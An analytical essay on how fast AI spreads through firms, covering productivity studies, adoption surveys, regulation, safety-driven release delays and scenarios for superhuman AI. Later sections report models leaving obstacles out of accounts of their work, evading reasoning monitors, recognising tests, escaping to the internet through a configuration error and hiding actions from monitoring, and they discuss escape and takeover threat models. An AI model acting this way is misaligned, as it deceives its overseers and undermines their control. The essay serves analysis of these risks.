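David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to the combination of electricity and a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers.

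The comparison with AI is imperfect because a firm can try AI for a monthly subscription without demolishing anything. But its old databases, job descriptions and approval rules are the equivalent of shafts and belts. A bank that uses AI to write the same reports for the same committees is doing roughly what the Taftville mill did.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose that 100 employees each produce one unit a day. When the firm brings in AI, ten of them spend a year rewriting procedures, cleaning up data and training colleagues. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten are building something of lasting value, but the accounts don't record it as an asset. After that year, they return to their usual work and the firm produces 120 units a day. Measured productivity then rises by a third, from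 90 to 120, although the gain since the beginning is 20%.

Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built a model of this effect and applied it to computers in the United States. When they counted the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

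Their work gives a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI is useless. But the figures would also be weak if AI were useless, so a dip can't be evidence that a boom is coming. The J-curve also explains only part of the delay in electrification. Most of the gains of the 1920s did not yet exist to be measured in 1910, because few manufacturers had built the new kind of factory.

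### How the slowest task sets the pace

Amdahl's law, which Liang applied to research, also applies to ordinary business. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours of work, eight of them spent reading documents and writing letters and two inspecting the damage. If AI makes the eight hours instant, the claim still takes two hours, so the same staff can handle at most five times as many claims. The limit would be twofold if AI removed half of the work and 20-fold if it removed 95%. Automating the last few tasks therefore increases capacity far more than automating the first few. New work can cancel some of the gain. If someone has to spend an hour checking what the AI wrote, the claim takes three hours and the speed-up falls to 3.3-fold.

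Even this fivefold gain assumes that the people who used to read documents can now inspect damage. If they aren't qualified to, and the inspectors were already busy, the firm can't handle more claims until it trains or hires more inspectors. It can only handle the same number with fewer clerks. To get the full gain, it has to move people to the tasks AI can't do, which is one reason reorganisation matters so much.

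### What happened when programmers wrote code faster

Two studies from 2026 followed this problem in software, where AI is most advanced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so the researchers consider it an unusually favourable case.

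He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from everything else going on at the company, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard, though they argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

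Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first adopted AI and had almost doubled nine months later. Their pull requests also got larger, so they weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The company dealt with this mostly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer pull requests and approved more of them silently. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality, although He and colleagues couldn't measure security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain. A firm can evidently remove a human bottleneck if it is willing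 to rely less on human checks, but not where the law requires those checks.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, until it reached users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in a given week might have been using it privately. The table shows how much activity increased after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

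| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by how poorly code from AI can replace the human effort that comes after it, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. They measure this with an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs can't replace each other at all and rises as they become more interchangeable. Their estimate is 0.25. A simple case with equal weights shows what this means:

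output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code and H is the later human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If the firm also increases human effort in the later stages by 50%, the limit rises to 89%. As with the insurance claims, most of the benefit depends on moving people to the work that remains.

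Another bottleneck appeared after release. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after release hasn't risen in any of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra apps are poor or customers need time to find them. Their data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where a gain might appear sooner. Both studies also end before the models of autumn 2026, which may take over more of the later stages.

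### How many firms use AI

Surveys from the past year put the share of firms that use AI at from a fifth to more than four fifths, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use. The Census Bureau, which has the longest American series, used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, reports that this share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025, the bureau began to ask whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share was then about 18%, but much of the apparent jump came from the change in wording.

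On the new question, the share rose four points in eight months to reach 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI in August 2026. Because larger firms are more likely to use AI, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, gives a much higher figure when it weights firms by number of employees.

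Other surveys cover different groups. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of individuals about whether they use generative AI at work. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports on a survey of senior executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) gives the results of a US Chamber of Commerce survey, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme.

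| Group | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | July 2026 | 22% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US individuals, at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| US small businesses, Chamber of Commerce | 2026 | 66% |
| Owners from the Goldman Sachs programme | August 2026 | 86% |

The Census Bureau's figure is probably the best guide to the typical American firm, because the bureau surveys a representative sample and asks about AI use in the previous two weeks. It may miss employees who use a chatbot without telling their managers. The Goldman Sachs figure comes from a group of ambitious owners, so it isn't a good guide to small businesses in general.

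The surveys agree more closely on how deeply businesses use AI. In the four-country study, 89% of executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, and they expected it to add an average of only 1.4% over the next three. Of the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 18% had fully integrated it into their main operations. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that only 6% of the workers who used AI had it run tasks with minimal human involvement, and that about one in ten respondents had been offered formal training.

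Large firms are further along, but the effect on their profits is still hard to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The J-curve would predict this for firms that are still reorganising, but it could also happen because the agents aren't yet worth much.

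Personal use has spread further than business use. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about a tenth of the world's population. Growth in use at work hasn't always been steady. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cites a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025. In another survey, the share of working-age adults using it daily at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. The slowdown seems to have been brief, since Allen finds that work use grew fastest in the last quarter of 2025.

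AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI. Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year around the end of 2025, and cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that technology companies would need about $650 billion a year to justify their spending on infrastructure. Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, according to one source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* attributed its September figure of nearly $70 billion to unnamed sources. If both figures are right, the two companies together were earning at a rate of about $135 billion a year, more than double Mint's figure for the whole industry.

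Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose by only about a fifth. Much of the new money must therefore come from existing customers who now use much more AI, or from individuals and firms abroad. At the company studied by He and colleagues, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, growth that a count of firms using AI would not show. Even so, $135 billion is only a little over 0.1% of the world's economic output.

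### Personal computers and the internet at the same age

To compare how quickly technologies spread, researchers have to measure each from a similar starting point. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure from the first mass-market product. For personal computers this was the IBM PC in 1981, for the internet its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and for generative AI the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three.

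Generative AI has also spread much faster at work than the PC did. Three years after the IBM PC came out, about a quarter of American workers used a computer in their jobs, and the share didn't pass 40% until around 1990. Generative AI reached 41% in three years, according to Allen.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparisons between the adoption of generative AI and the PC ignore how much people use each technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. PCs were also expensive, so people who bought one had good reason to use it, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They conclude that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC, depending on the measure.

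They are right about intensity, but the low cost of trying AI is also a reason to expect faster adoption. People already have the computers, phones and internet connections that AI needs, and a superhuman system could reach them the same way. Alexander estimated that AI would need about ten years to take over half of knowledge work, by halving the PC's 20 years. The figures for first use would justify cutting the PC's 20 years by more than half, but they are much weaker evidence of how soon firms will hand over whole jobs, which is what his diffusion gap measures.

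### Law, liability and public resistance

Some delays remain even when a firm is eager to reorganise. Licensing laws reserve many tasks, such as prescribing drugs or certifying that a bridge is safe, for qualified people. An AI might do all the calculations, but a licensed person still has to sign, so the number of licensed people limits how much work can be done. If it is unclear whether the developer or the user is liable for an AI's mistake, a cautious firm may also wait for a court to decide, which can't happen until somebody has suffered harm and sued. Procurement delays public bodies further, because they usually have to publish their requirements, invite bids and find the money in a budget written the year before.

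IDx-DR, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, had to overcome most of these obstacles one after another. Diabetes can damage the retina, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina to determine whether a patient needs to see a specialist, without a doctor looking at the pictures. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, reporting that it identified 87% of patients with more than mild disease.

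Clinics could now buy the system, but American insurers generally pay for procedures that have a billing code, and there wasn't one for an eye examination by AI. A code came into force in January 2021, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, set a national price a year later. The maker accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and bought malpractice insurance. Each clinic still needed a camera, someone to operate it and a specialist to treat the patients the system identified. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, but in a 2023 study in *NEJM AI*, Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims under the new code in a large database of insurance records.

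A more accurate system would have helped with few of these steps. It might have needed a smaller trial, and insurers might have paid for it sooner if it clearly saved many people's sight. But the nearly four years between authorisation and a national price had little to do with how well the software worked.

Governments can also shorten such delays. David and Wright attribute part of the fall in electricity prices after 1914 to political changes that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns and let them build regional networks. The FDA now lets makers of AI devices get some future changes approved in advance instead of applying again for each update. Narayanan and Kapoor cited the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems as a limit on the speed of adoption. The European Union has since postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The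 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

An accident can also lead to tighter laws. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices, American regulators introduced new rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. A serious failure in an AI-run hospital could lead to similar limits within months. Small businesses also worry about having to follow different state rules on privacy and AI. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, six in ten said they feared the legal costs of complying, though the Chamber lobbies for business and has an interest in the answer.

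Workers and customers can resist a technology for reasons unrelated to whether it works. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993. More than thirty years later, dockworkers on the east coast of the United States won a contract that rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 23% of small firms had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. This is a small sign of resistance, because each firm may have gained only a few such customers.

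### Whether new firms could replace slow ones

Old firms don't have to change if new ones can take their customers. A firm founded around AI has no old procedures to rewrite and no staff to retrain. The history of electricity partly supports this objection, since much of the progress of the 1920s came from new plants. Within one company, He and colleagues found a similar pattern. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, which wasn't statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern programming tools, so its age may not be the whole explanation.

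New firms still need time to grow. If AI-based firms began with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it after about five and a half years. At 50% growth a year, they would need more than nine. App-based taxi services grew quickly in New York. Uber started there in 2011 without waiting for the city to reform its taxi licences, and by 2017 such services were carrying more passengers than the yellow taxis. Online retail has grown more slowly. Amazon began selling books in 1995, and thirty years later online sales were only about 16% of American retail sales.

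New firms will probably enter fastest in markets where they can sell over the internet and need no licence, such as translation, marketing or simple software. Even there, the app stores show that making a new product is much easier than finding users for it, and every competitor has the same AI. A new hospital, by contrast, would need the same permits, insurance contracts and licensed doctors as an old one. Established firms can also buy a successful newcomer or copy it, as many manufacturers copied Henry Ford's methods, which he openly promoted.

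Customers may bypass both kinds of firm by doing the work themselves with AI. In the survey that PYMNTS reports, small businesses that used AI frequently estimated that they were losing 7% of their revenue this way. The same firms estimated that AI saved them more than that by replacing outside help they used to pay for, though both figures are owners' guesses. A customer who asks a chatbot to draft a contract doesn't have to reorganise a business and usually needs nobody's permission, so this use could spread long before most law firms change how they work.

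## Whether superhuman AI would speed up its own rollout or act without one

Earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how fast superhuman AI would spread. The adoption rates of electric motors, computers and the internet largely reflect how long people took to reorganize their work around them. People had to redesign factories for electric motors, for example. A superhuman AI could do much of this work itself by connecting itself to a firm's databases, rewriting the procedures and teaching the staff. It might also have large effects before most firms had adopted it.

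### Who does the work of integration

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects AI to learn each job itself, as a person does. He contrasts this with the views of economists, who tend to think that people will have to adapt AI to each new line of work, and of many AI researchers, who expect other AIs to do the adapting. His example is a new remote-controlled robot. An ordinary person can try the controls and improve within hours, so nobody has to breed a new kind of human to operate it.

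Suppose 1,000 kinds of workplace each need a team of five engineers for six months to adapt an AI to the job. With human engineers, that is 2,500 person-years. AI engineers could run all 1,000 projects at once and might finish within weeks, if they had enough chips and didn't have to wait for slow tests. If Byrnes is right, the projects wouldn't be needed, and each copy of the AI would spend its first days or weeks learning the job.

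An AI that learns like an employee could also take over an employee's work without the firm having to reorganise first. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, because the motor turned the same shafts. By contrast, an AI that did a clerk's job for a hundredth of the cost would save money from the first month, even if reorganising later saved much more. Firms might still limit what the AI could do at first, just as they don't let even fast-learning new employees approve large payments on their first day.

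In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander argues that adoption could take less than his median estimate of ten years, mainly because AI could install itself. A company that adopted computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software. With AGI, a company could sign a contract one day, and the AI could start integrating itself the next and plan the staff's training. Alexander thinks this consideration outweighs the others once AI is superintelligent.

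### Which obstacles greater intelligence would remove

Technical integration is the obstacle that better AI would reduce the most. Connecting old databases, cleaning up records and rewriting software are digital tasks, and an AI can test its work as it goes. Copies of the AI could serve 10,000 firms at once, as long as the developer had the chips to run them. Unwritten knowledge would take longer to acquire. An AI could learn which customers pay late by watching the accounts department for a few weeks, but it might have to wait until the end of the year to see how the firm closes its books.

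Staff skills would also matter less. An AI tutor could teach each employee separately, and staff would have little to learn if they could give instructions in ordinary language. They would still have to decide what they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that deciding this takes a surprisingly large share of the effort when a firm hires outsiders to write software. A more intelligent AI would ask better questions, but some customers only discover what they want when they see a draft.

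Trust takes longer, because it depends on a record of results. Under the rule Kalra and Paddock used for self-driving cars, a bank would need about 30,000 decisions without a serious error to be 95% confident that such errors happen less than once in 10,000 decisions. That would take one bank 300 days at 100 decisions a day, or three days if a hundred such banks pooled their records. But a bad loan can take years to default, however intelligent the AI is.

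Greater ability can even make trust harder to establish. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of descriptions of its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's safety document, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Good test results are weaker evidence if a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Byrnes says brain-like AI would add another difficulty, because it might fail to do something dangerous during a test and work out how to do it later.

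AI could get through some legal obstacles faster by writing an application in minutes, designing a more efficient trial and answering a regulator's questions overnight, but it couldn't shorten a consultation period fixed by law or sign in place of a licensed engineer. Alexander expects AI to start in jobs that need no government approval and to use its record there to win permission elsewhere. He notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo by only about five years.

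Zvi goes further in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), where he criticises people who think that no mind, however advanced, could overcome red tape. He discusses whether an extremely persuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years and for under $50 billion, using existing construction methods. The policy writer Dean Ball said no. Zvi essentially says yes, but "not without incidentally taking over at least the California government". He thereby concedes a good deal to Ball, since in this case the law would stop being an obstacle only because elected lawmakers had lost control of it.

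Physical equipment would be the slowest to change. If one AI could learn to operate any robot, software would no longer hold robotics back, but factories would still have to make the robots. If there were a million suitable robots and the number doubled every year, reaching a billion would take ten years. AI could shorten the doubling time by designing cheaper robots and better factories.

Alexander also estimates how soon after AGI an AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century of technological progress in a single year. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than 2 years, 50% less than 10 and 75% less than 50. The delay could be long partly because people usually find the next improvement by working with the current technology. If each generation of technology takes more than a year to spread, no intelligence could fit a hundred generations into one year.

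The net effect would differ greatly between industries. An online shop might need ten months to connect an AI to its systems and train its staff, and a superhuman AI might cut that to two weeks. A hospital might need the same ten months plus fourteen for approvals, contracts, equipment and a supervised trial. If the AI could shorten only the first ten months, the hospital's total would fall from 24 months to 14 and a half.

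### Who decides how much authority AI gets

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that an AI able to run a hospital can't do so until somebody lets it. They distinguish capability, which they expect to grow indefinitely, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People can limit an AI's power by giving it only the access a task requires, auditing it, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage such limits, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

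They concede that requiring a person to approve every decision would remove much of the benefit. The reviewers would start to approve everything, or the firm would lose business to a less careful competitor. Similarly, at the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI increased the workload. Zvi expects that people who rely more on superhuman AI will reliably outcompete those who rely on it less.

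The reply is therefore most convincing for courts, public hospitals and other institutions that rivals can't easily replace. It is weaker for software or online trade, where a cautious firm can lose its customers within a year or two. It also assumes that AI stays within the limits people set. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and a government that feared an enemy's AI might hand over authority to AI much faster than a hospital would.

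### Large effects without wide use

An AI developer can adopt its own new system more easily than anyone else can. Its engineers already understand the system and can tolerate its faults, and the company owns the chips and usually needs no licence to use the system for research. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 internally before releasing it, though according to Infobae it first studied the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems more strictly and built a central control room that can stop the model's tasks. If internal use speeds up research, the public may see only a sudden jump in the next release.

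Some of what an AI produces can also spread without anyone else adopting the AI. A mathematical proof, for example, has to be found only once. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs, which OpenAI has published as manuscripts. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the proof, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Byrnes had cited that hypothesis as a problem that even billions of dollars might not have solved.

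Software repairs spread almost as easily. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that popular web software uses. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions, which protect people who have never used OpenAI's products. A drug formula is harder to put to use. It can be sent across the world in a second, but the drug still has to be tested in trials and made in a factory. In nursing and teaching, the AI has to work separately for every patient or pupil.

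Unreleased systems can also affect people who never chose to use them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached an outside company's systems. OpenAI (2026) says the pre-release model involved was a research prototype never intended for the public.

Byrnes expects superhuman AI to exist before anyone has released an AI of the new kind, and perhaps before its developers have used it much themselves. He thinks the chips would cost so little that the developers would need little revenue. Their engineers would do better to spend time on obvious improvements than on preparing the current version for customers. Worries about safety or ethics might also delay a release, and people would need time to study a new system before offering it widely. LLM companies differ because sales help pay for their data centres. If the new method also needed a lot of compute, its developers would have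 the same reason to sell early versions.

Safety concerns have given LLM companies a reason to hold systems back. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some employees want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Mills's sources are anonymous, and neither company has published enough results for outsiders to judge the size of the gap. She notes that the internal models don't yet surpass people in virtually every field. Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

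Wide use of weaker AI might prepare the world for superhuman AI. Christiano suggests that safe AI systems could use up the opportunities that a dangerous one would need to gain power quickly, such as poorly protected chips or profitable trades that nobody has made. Byrnes replies that a far more intelligent system would find opportunities its predecessors couldn't see, even after five years of mediocre AGI in every office. The repair of Brotli is a small example of what Christiano describes, but whether thousands of such repairs would be enough depends on how much more capable the next system is.

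Alexander expects adoption to matter more for this danger. He thinks people would probably lose the ability to stop a hostile AI only if it were superhuman and widely used, or so much stronger that it needed less adoption. He gives a 25% chance that this happens within 3 years of AGI, 50% within 10 and 75% within 50. It could happen sooner if AI first became superhuman at persuasion.

### Safety as a cause of delay

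OpenAI delayed its research and its releases several times in 2026. The dates in the table come from Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

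| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run |
| 3 September | Began to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training, with internet access cut off |
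| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI then limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI wasn't satisfied that it would avoid unauthorised behaviour (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

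The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the production safeguards, according to The Straits Times, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs.

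OpenAI's delays have been short so far, though it has written of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and affected only some of its work. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's index, 25 days amounts to about one point. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it gave up on 6.1. Delays this short hardly matter if adoption takes decades, but they would matter much more if a single training run could produce a superhuman system.

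A pause in training delays the next system for everyone, while a restricted release delays it only for people outside the developer. The developer can keep using the system for research, so the gap between internal and public AI may grow. In one of OpenAI's tests of attacks on browser software, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Infobae reports that the newer model is less useful for permitted security work because OpenAI tightened its limits. Only a smaller, separately approved group was due to get a version that refuses less.

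Longer delays are possible. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers judge the progress of their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss described earlier. He wants them to agree on a score that nobody will go beyond until their ability to monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Assuming natural logarithms, the score translates into the chance that a model typically gives to the correct next word fragment:

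typical chance = e^(−log-perplexity)

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's figure of about 0.91 for GPT-4, a typical chance of 40%. After OpenAI upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began to arrive one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. Developers would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing which abilities lay beyond it.

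The measure also depends on how a developer splits text into fragments. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more fragments per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per fragment. If two models predict a text equally well but one splits it into 1.5 times as many fragments, that model scores 0.60 when the other scores 0.90. Developers could correct for this by measuring the loss per character. Progress outside text prediction is harder to correct for. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although reasoning models made great progress in that time. Pachocki's proposal also allows for "other measurements".

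Nobody has agreed to such a limit. Exame reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt to releases, though Anthropic delayed one stage of pretraining to improve its security. On 23 November, the day after Pachocki's post, OpenAI began adding another version of GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT.

### The four combinations

AI could improve suddenly or gradually, and people could adopt it quickly or slowly. Few forecasters fit neatly into one of the four combinations, so the table lists those who come closest.

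| Progress and adoption | What most people would see | How much warning they would have | Who comes closest to expecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and fast | Ordinary life, then upheaval within months | At most a year or two, mostly inside laboratories | *AI 2027*; Byrnes, but without normal adoption |
| Sudden and slow | Astonishing laboratory results, mostly familiar jobs | Little before superhuman AI, years before jobs change | Alexander's median estimates |
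| Gradual and fast | Each new generation of AI changes work soon after release | Several years, with little time to respond to each change | Christiano |
| Gradual and slow | Uneven change over decades | Decades | Narayanan and Kapoor |

If progress were sudden and adoption fast, a superhuman system might reach customers through the apps and data connections they already use. In Byrnes's version, it might escape onto the internet before anyone had offered it for sale. LLMs would be better, cheaper and much more common by then, and an early form of the new AI might be making money in robotics, but most people would see no sign that a superhuman system was close. Byrnes thinks a group that was far ahead and kept its method secret could slow the final stage by months at best. Pachocki's warning suggests how a large company could end up in a similar position. He thinks AI research could find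 many simple improvements that people have missed, and The Free Press Journal reports that he expects this might produce an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027.

Sudden progress with slow adoption would look more like an extreme version of late 2026, when an unreleased model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while only about a fifth of American firms said they used AI. Workers would have years to prepare for changes to their jobs. Governments might have very little warning of dangerous abilities, because most of the evidence would be inside a few companies. Governments would therefore depend heavily on outside evaluators with access to unreleased models.

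Slow adoption could also make an early, frightening accident less likely. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before people lose the ability to stop a hostile AI, an AI disaster or near-disaster will scare them as much as the September 11 attacks did. Such an accident would most likely involve an AI that controlled something important but still acted erratically. If people gave AI only small jobs until it was reliable, a superhuman system might appear in a laboratory first, and a hostile one would probably be clever enough to wait.

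If progress were gradual and adoption fast, people would see changes at work and in economic statistics well before superhuman AI arrived, as Christiano expects. They would encounter each generation's faults while the systems were still fairly weak. But workers might retrain for jobs that the next generation of AI could also do, and a law that took three years to pass might apply to systems that firms had already replaced.

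If both progress and adoption were slow, courts, schools and firms could learn from their mistakes. But for many years, people couldn't be sure they were in this situation. Byrnes expects the new method to look unimpressive until no more than two years before superhuman AI, and perhaps until much closer to it, so the years before a sudden jump could look like the early part of a slow, steady change.

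The combinations could also occur in sequence. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Around the same time, laboratories produce an AI capable of a century's progress in a year, and it spreads very quickly. People would have had most of a decade to get used to AI at work, but might have little time to prepare for the much more powerful AI.
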